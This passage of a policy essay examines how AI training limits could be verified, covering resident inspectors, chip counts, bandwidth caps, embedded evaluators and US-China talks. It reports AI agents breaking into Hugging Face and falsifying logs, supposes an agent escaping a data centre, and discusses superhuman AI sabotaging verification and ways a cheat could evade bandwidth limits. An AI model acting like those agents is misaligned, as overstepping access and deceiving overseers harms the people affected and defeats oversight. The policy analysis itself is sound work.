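Resident inspectors would remove the gap between visits. The MIRI draft notes that the United States already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. For AI sites, the draft proposes that American and Chinese inspectors approve in writing every training run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts. They would check the training code against a list of permitted methods and could not remove data or storage devices from the site. The example site can perform 10^22 FLOP in about four minutes, so inspectors would have to approve runs every day.

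It would also take a lot of people. Covering one post around the clock takes about five staff, so two posts at each of 100 sites would need about 1,000. And the host would be showing its code to a rival's representatives every day. Scher and Thiergart mention inspectors who live on site and have limited contact with their home country, which would protect the host better but might make the job hard to fill.

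Inspectors can keep a chip count current with less burden on the host by checking everything that enters and leaves through the gates. The new count is the last count plus arrivals minus departures. Scher and Thiergart think existing fences and cameras would probably be good enough if both sides could monitor them. Inside, cameras pointed at the racks could show whether anyone had replaced a chip or moved a cable. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors sites this way, with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors around the world.

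| Measure | What it keeps up to date | Main cost | Feasibility and time needed, by Scher and Thiergart's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored gates | The number of chips on site | Searches of deliveries, repairs and staff | High, under 2 years |
| Seals and video surveillance of chips | Whether anyone has moved or altered them | Slower repairs, and cameras that may record secrets | High, 1–5 years |
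| Sensors for chip activity | Power use and network traffic | Mass production, and a rival's devices near the servers | High, 1–3 years |
| Limits on links between chips | Whether the chips could join a large training run | Slow loading of models, and trouble with images and video | High, under 1 or 2 years |

The estimates date from November 2024, and the one for sensors now looks too short. Scher and Thiergart allowed up to a couple of years for mass production because they thought the world had a few million high-performance AI chips. Epoch AI has since counted about 20 million leading ones. Fewer sensors would be needed if each covered a whole rack or hall.

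Instruments also need updating when the host's work changes. Scher and Thiergart propose that an inspector read the host's code once, confirm that the chips are doing permitted work, and record their power use and network traffic. Inspectors would later compare new readings with this baseline and ask to see the code again only if the pattern changed. They would need to see the code much less often at a site that runs the same model for a year, but a host that changes its model or software every few weeks would have to show its code almost as often.

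Limits on the links between groups of chips would prevent some kinds of training rather than detect them. Scher and Thiergart use Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, as an example, with the chips divided into groups of 128. Ordinary training requires each group to send and receive about 131 gigabytes a second, while answering questions requires only about 85 kilobytes a second, 1.5 million times less. They assume that a cheat could reduce the training traffic 10,000-fold, to about 13 megabytes a second. A limit of 125 kilobytes a second would still slow that training run roughly 100-fold.

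Newer methods have already reduced that margin. Of the internet training experiments described earlier, one compressed traffic 146-fold and another had sites exchange results only every 500 steps. If a cheat could get the full savings from both, which nobody has shown for a model this large, training would need about 1.8 megabytes a second, and the same limit would slow it only about 14-fold. Reinforcement learning that consists mostly of generating text might hardly slow down.

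The bandwidth limits would also burden honest hosts. At 125 kilobytes a second, loading Llama 3.1 onto a group of chips would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest opening the links for large transfers, perhaps every 48 hours. Inspectors would have to make sure nobody used those openings for training. Models that produce images or video might need exemptions and closer supervision.

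If none of this gives enough assurance, the MIRI draft would require the host to switch the chips off. Visitors can check this fairly easily by looking at the power supply, but the host loses all the work the chips were doing.

**Thresholds also need a way to change.** Under the MIRI draft, officials would test models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to see how capable they had become. The head of the technical body could then lower a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. The draft also provides for a full review every three years, which alone would be far too slow. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it falls 27-fold between reviews. A fixed timetable of cuts would let companies plan, but it would be too strict if progress slowed and too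 lax if it sped up. Emergency changes could follow the evidence more closely, but they might make a training run illegal when it was already under way.

### Could inspections be ready in time?

Arms-control inspections have usually taken years to arrange. The 1991 START I treaty on long-range nuclear weapons followed nine years of intermittent negotiation. Of the cases described earlier, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty was not ratified for 16 years, and Argentina and Brazil took about four years to set up their inspectorate. But the American seismologists were at work in Kazakhstan within six weeks of their agreement.

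Technical preparation also takes time, although some of it could happen during the talks. The MIRI draft cites an estimate of two to five years to develop security features that would let inspectors monitor chips remotely, even if a capable state tried to defeat them. The draft, written more than a year after that estimate, reports no known significant progress and estimates that the work would still take the full two to five years.

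How serious these delays are depends on how fast AI develops. The MIRI draft reports that some independent experts' median estimates for when AI will be able to automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033. According to the draft, AI systems might then develop substantially superhuman successors within months or a few years. Scher and Thiergart doubt that verification methods designed for today's threats would withstand sabotage by such systems, so inspections would have to be working before those systems exist.

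If the 2028 date is right, governments that began talks now would have roughly two years. They could probably organise trial visits, gates and cameras, but not another START I or a new generation of secure chips. If the date is 2033, they would have time for an agreement at the pace of Argentina and Brazil and for most of the instruments in the table, but not for nine years of negotiation. Many other forecasters expect slower progress and think AI that can do most human work is decades away, which would leave time to negotiate a treaty in the usual way.

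A long negotiation could still do harm even if progress towards human-level AI were slow. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year for nine years, a strong assumption, they would need about 20,000 times less computation for the same result. A training run that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 5 × 10^21, which 16 H100 chips could do in under four days. Negotiators who began with a limit suited to today's data centres would have to replace it before signing.

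Governments could save time by settling the main rights of access in the treaty and leaving technical details to a body that can change them quickly. They can also start with steps that don't require a treaty. An appendix to the MIRI draft sketches a sequence in which the United States and China first exchange information on data-centre locations and capacity once a year and give notice of major training runs, then jointly test ways of checking chip use. Yearly figures would be too old to catch a violation, but each side could use them to practise counting chips at one of the other's sites while negotiators were still working out thresholds.

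## Would AI developers and rival governments admit each other's visitors?

In the autumn of 2026, two leading AI developers let outside assessors into their offices, and the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks about AI risks. Both steps give some idea of how much access developers and governments will now grant, and to whom, though neither has brought a rival's representatives inside a data centre.

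### The outsiders already inside

Developers became more open after an alarming incident in the summer of 2026. Nearly 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that the agents tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Site visitors would also rely on logs, and a host could unknowingly give them false ones.

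*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave the break-in as one of two reasons for slowing down improvements in AI. The other was that AI systems had begun to help build their own successors. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, proposed that every leading developer take in embedded evaluators. They would check whether the developer follows its own safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished models. He called this the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable, and committed Anthropic to it regardless of what its competitors did. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match the commitment.

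On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had admitted six people from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customers' data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks and incidents, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified.

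Anthropic considers information about computing power and training too commercially sensitive to publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes this as one reason for giving evaluators deep access, so that they can see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. METR's team may therefore be able to find out how much computation a training run used. But the reported arrangement covers offices and internal tools, and nobody has mentioned counting chips or visiting data centers.

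OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations. Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation. METR will look at OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study models during training.

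These assessors may see very valuable material. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI will share copies of partly trained models, source code and training data, depending on the evaluation. Visitors counting chips would ask for none of this and would leave much sooner. Six people working for four months spend roughly 500 person-days, while a team of eight visiting for a week spends 40. Developers seem to care more about whom an outsider works for than about what the outsider sees.

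Even so, several researchers said that OpenAI's programme fell well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four teams seemed free to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could discourage someone who knows about a violation from reporting it. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, and that it expects its relationships with the assessors to deepen.

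In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed OpenAI's choice of partners but thought the company was retreating from Altman's pledge. In a later essay, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he blamed intellectual property, arguing that full access is expensive and annoying because even a well-meaning company has some to hide. His explanation seems right, since Anthropic withholds the design of its models even from METR.

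### Auditors, regulators and a proposed law

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have also promised outside audits. In September 2026 their leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Under this voluntary agreement, each company puts controls on its models, has an internal team check them, appoints an external auditor or evaluator, and forms an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could pass very different audits.

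On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will aim for the board committee to have met by then. The auditors are to assess whether a company would notice its models misbehaving, for example by entering computer systems without authorization. The reported terms do not include checking how many chips the company owns.

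Regulators have legal powers that invited assessors lack. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computation they used in training. The European Commission can demand those documents, evaluate a model directly and request its source code. American companies that offer such models in Europe have to comply, so the Act is one of the few existing ways for a foreign authority to learn about training compute. However, its rules for these models give the Commission no specific right to tour a data centre. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to cooperate with official inspections and explain their training data and algorithms.

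| Arrangement | Who examines the company | What they may examine | What they may learn about compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded team | Six people from METR | Internal systems, training and safeguards | Possibly how much each run used |
| OpenAI's pilots | Staff of four organisations | Selected models, code, data and monitoring | Possibly details of one large run |
| White House accord | An auditor each company hires | Whether controls on models work | Nothing specified |
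| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Documents, models and source code | The developer's own figures |
| China's generative AI rules | Chinese regulators | Training data and algorithms | Nothing specified |

None of these arrangements is reciprocal. A European official who reads an American company's figures doesn't show the company or the US government anything in return.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposes turning some of the voluntary steps into law. He compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. Those examiners have legal powers, whereas METR works under an agreement with the company that chose it. His proposed law would require all leading developers to accept evaluators. It would also let regulators block dangerous models and require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model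 to help build the next one, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

Amodei would rather set thresholds for what models can do than cap computing power. But a site visitor who counts chips can learn something about computing power and almost nothing about what a model can do. The waiting period would also be hard to check from a data centre, because an older model and a newer one could be writing research code on the same chips, and only someone with access to the company's systems could tell which was which.

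Embedded evaluators and site visitors could still be useful to each other. Amodei says that Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. In that time, the 100,000-chip site in the earlier example could perform about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. An evaluator who can read the job schedule could check whether the training had started, while a visitor on the floor would see only that the chips were busy. But the evaluator knows only about the jobs on the schedule. If those jobs account for 90,000 chips and visitors count 100,000 in the building, the evaluator and visitors would have to compare figures to discover that 10,000 chips are unaccounted for.

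### Visits between companies

Companies could also inspect each other directly, with OpenAI's engineers counting chips at an Anthropic site and Anthropic's engineers doing the same at an OpenAI site. Competition law makes this risky. American and European law both restrict agreements between competitors, and companies that exchange information about current capacity or future plans can end up coordinating without signing anything. A data centre tour would reveal this kind of information, including how many chips a competitor has and how much room it has for more.

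The legal risk would be greater if the visits checked a joint promise to slow down, because an agreement among the largest suppliers to hold back their products looks much like a cartel. Amodei accepts that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a New Indian Express opinion article about his September essay, his plan includes an antitrust exemption. A government that wanted companies to visit each other would probably have to pass such an exemption or order the visits.

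An independent firm could avoid some of this trouble by counting the chips at both companies and reporting only whether each count matched the declaration, so neither company would learn the other's total. METR is already partly in this position, since it has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. But according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the work of METR's team there. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also makes it harder for METR to notice a discrepancy that only a comparison of the two companies would reveal.

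Trade secrets were also an obstacle in negotiations with the evaluators. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more open. A developer that won't show a nonprofit how its models are built is even less likely to show a competitor. A visit limited to counting chips would not involve the models, but a competitor would also like to know how many chips a developer has.

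Some competing AI companies also do business with each other. Google, for instance, rents chips to Anthropic, so it already knows roughly how much of its own hardware Anthropic uses. With the customer's permission, a rival in this position could confirm part of the customer's declaration without a site visit, but it would not know about chips the customer rents elsewhere.

So far companies have matched each other's promises instead of exchanging visits. Amodei argues that good practices spread through competition for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. Embedded evaluators might be an example, since OpenAI promised them soon after Anthropic did and announced its first ones a month after METR's team. But OpenAI was also under heavy pressure.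 Around the time of its announcement, California sued it over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI itself linked the evaluators' assessments to its commitments under the White House accord.

Whatever the cause, OpenAI offered less access than Anthropic, and Anthropic had no agreement to enforce. Under a reciprocal arrangement, Anthropic could have restricted evaluators' access to its own models until OpenAI offered more, but that would be strange if it believed the evaluators made those models safer. Reciprocity gives a reluctant host a reason to open up, but it adds little when the host already benefits from being inspected.

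### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September 2026. Afterwards the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss the risks and benefits of AI, which Trump prefers to call super intelligence. The next meeting was to take place by November. The two countries would also set up a communication channel for serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said what kinds of incidents would qualify.

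China's Foreign Ministry announced the same two steps. It said that it respected the American wording but did not adopt it, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that a ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, later described the dialogue as resting on respect, fairness and reciprocity, and said that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. Chinese officials use "reciprocity" about relations with Washington in general, and Guo did not apply it to inspections, so the word may not signal openness to an exchange of visits.

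Public accounts do not make clear whether a formal round of talks took place in November. In a speech that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China had "begun that important work by establishing a new dialogue", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology, but described no results. Neither government is reported to have mentioned verification, data centres or visits.

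The incident channel could still create a need for site visits. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger for using it would be an AI agent that accesses websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Triolo thinks technical staff would have to run the channel.

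Suppose Beijing reports that an AI agent escaped from a Chinese data centre and reached an American hospital's network, and that the company running the data centre has shut the agent down. American officials would have only Beijing's word for the shutdown. They might ask to see the records or to send two engineers, and Beijing would expect the same treatment after the next American accident. The visitors would at least have a narrow question to answer, but they would be suspicious and their host embarrassed.

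Chris McGuire, who worked at the National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that relations between the two governments will allow much more than the September results. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so both are reluctant to accept limits. McGuire still sees some value in talking, because it could help each government understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure.

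### When would a rival want visits?

Whether visits are worth having depends partly on what each side would do if it trusted the other. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* summarises a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains, how costly it would be to lose control of the technology, and how uncertain the players are that there is a prize at all. The model produces four situations:

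- In Safe Harmony, both sides pause.
- In Preemption, both race.
- In Trust, both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will race.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

Visits would add little in the first situation, and in the second neither side would have any restraint for visitors to check. They are most useful in Trust. Let q be the chance that the other side keeps its promise to pause, A the amount by which a side prefers pausing together to racing alone, and L the amount it loses by pausing alone, compared with both racing. Pausing is the better choice when

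q × A > (1 − q) × L, or q > L / (A + L)

With made-up values of A = 2 and L = 20, a side needs to be at least 91 per cent sure that the other will comply before it pauses. If visits would reveal cheating early enough for it to resume its own work and lose only 5, the threshold falls to 71 per cent. The visits reduce the harm from misplaced trust, even if they don't make the other side more honest. This only works if the visitors learn of a violation before it has done most of its damage, and quarterly visits would often be too late.

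In Subversion, A is negative for the laggard because it would rather race alone than pause together, so it wouldn't pause however much it trusted the leader. Cheating would stop being worthwhile only if visits caught the laggard often enough and the leader responded strongly enough. If the laggard would gain 5 by racing undetected and lose 10 by getting caught, the visits would need more than a one in three chance of catching it.

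*Who gets to set AI's speed?* classifies Amodei's September essay as Subversion because the essay assumes that China would keep going and recommends chip export controls to hold it back. In the model, however, Subversion ends when the laggard becomes more worried about catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply does not make it more worried. If the model is right, a better shared understanding of the risks, which McGuire sees as a benefit of talks, might do more to make visits possible than any improvement in inspection methods. But a two-player model with four quantities leaves out a great deal, including companies that disagree with their own governments.

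Public statements have discouraged such visits. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Bessent has said that nothing else would matter if China took the lead. If leaders on both sides believe the winner would gain this much, hardly any agreement will look safe to them.

### What each side would give up

An exchange of visits would expose more of the United States' AI computing capacity than China's, because the United States has about five times as much. The imbalance would be even greater if the Americans opened xAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee and the Chinese opened Huawei's data centre at Horinger. Chinese visitors would then see about 14 times as much capacity as American visitors. They could also study how the most advanced American sites arrange power, cooling and networks. Trump has made clear that he does not want to share the American lead.

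On the other hand, the leader has more to protect if a limit holds. The US government would like to know how many advanced chips China has obtained and how fast Huawei can make its own. American visitors could learn in an afternoon some of what the US has spent years piecing together from satellite images and customs records.

Beijing might refuse for that reason, particularly if some of its chips arrived in breach of American export controls. Amodei proposes both coordinating with China and tightening export controls, and he also wants to limit China's remote access to data centres abroad. From Washington's point of view, coordination and export controls are compatible, since the first addresses dangerous uses of AI and the second protects the American lead. A Chinese official asked to open a data centre might reasonably see them as a single policy, in which inspectors collect evidence and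 export officials act on it.

A chip count could embarrass China even if every chip were legal. A total far below foreign estimates would make China look weaker in every other negotiation, while one far above them might lead Washington to tighten export controls. China would gain most from visits if it believed that the United States was about to build something dangerous and might really stop. It would also gain recognition as an equal, which Guo's language suggests it values.

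Ownership complicates visits for both governments, but probably more for the American one. Private companies own most of the large American sites, and a promise by the US government does not by itself oblige them to admit foreign visitors. Some of these companies share buildings with customers who would object. The Chinese government can probably put more pressure on its companies than the US government can. White House officials could still ask the companies that signed the accord for a volunteer, perhaps at another meeting like the one on 3 December.

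Some companies may want to host visitors. Executives who would like the whole industry to slow down constantly hear that China won't, and evidence from inside Chinese data centres would help them answer that objection. But better evidence might not change what the companies do. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first, but also because he values the benefits of AI and thinks that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he wouldn't, visits could remove only one of his objections, and a government that negotiated them at great expense might find that its companies still didn't want the agreement.

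### From a shared count to a full halt

The most ambitious proposal is the MIRI draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous research, but people would keep access to current AI applications. Because the parties don't trust each other, the plan relies heavily on verification, including chip tracking and, as described earlier, resident inspectors and up to 20 suspect-site inspections a year. Scher and colleagues consider this much intrusion justified because they believe that building superintelligence too early could lead to human extinction. A government might well accept foreign inspectors in its data centres if it shares this view, but it would be conceding a great deal for very little benefit if it regards the danger as remote.

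Amodei's plan for working with China has four levels, from a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons to a full pause. One of the higher levels is a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve their successors. He compares it to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union, which capped missile numbers. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that satellites can count missiles, but nobody has built an instrument to measure how fast AI improves itself.

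The same article draws a more useful comparison with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Other countries could detect those tests from a distance. The negotiators reached agreement in part by leaving out underground tests, which could not be detected that way. An AI agreement that likewise limited only what countries could check would start with numbers of chips and large data centres, and leave self-improvement for later.

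The obvious drawback is that AI developers would move their effort into whatever the agreement left out, just as countries kept testing nuclear weapons underground for decades. If self-improving AI is the main danger, a limit on chips would address it only indirectly, by restricting how many experiments a developer could run at once, though that may still be worth something. Amodei accepts that developers might get around limits on inputs such as computing power, which helps to explain his preference for capability thresholds. But those thresholds require evaluators whom both countries trust to test the models. No such evaluators exist, and neither government has offered to let the other's experts test its companies' unreleased models.

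Others want the United States to go further, with or without China. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A country that adopted such a ban alone would have a much stronger interest in checking its rivals but less to bargain with, because it would already have given up what they wanted it to stop.

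*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a slower approach, in which an international agency would leave trial inspections of the largest clusters until late in its development. This is easier to reconcile with McGuire's view of the politics, but harder to reconcile with Amodei's view that AI agents could be capable of enormous damage within 6 to 12 months.

### A modest first exchange

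These positions leave room for a small experiment. The United States and China could each offer one commercial data centre that does no military work, and declare the chips in one hall. Engineers from each side would spend a few days at the other's site counting servers, checking a random sample of serial numbers and comparing the hall's power use with the declaration. They would not see models, code or customers' data. The technical staff who run the incident channel could organise the visits, and would get to know the people they might have to call in an emergency.

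Each host would choose the site, which would make the visit a poor test of honesty but would make agreement much easier. China could pick a hall of Huawei chips, which would avoid questions about smuggled American ones. The two governments could also promise not to use the visit records to enforce export controls, and to pair halls of similar size so that neither side opened much more than the other.

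Among the embedded evaluators, Apollo is allowed to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI, and METR is allowed to comment on Anthropic's redactions. Visitors to a data centre would need the same right so that they could report what they had not seen.

McGuire could support this as confidence-building without expecting much to follow. Scher and colleagues would see it as practice for a register of AI chips and for the halt they want governments to agree on before anyone builds superintelligence. Amodei could use it to show that some cooperation with China is possible, but he would keep the export controls and he rejects the halt. He would rather limit what models can do than how much computing they use. His next step would therefore be to get evaluators into Chinese AI companies, though nobody has yet explained why Beijing would agree to that.
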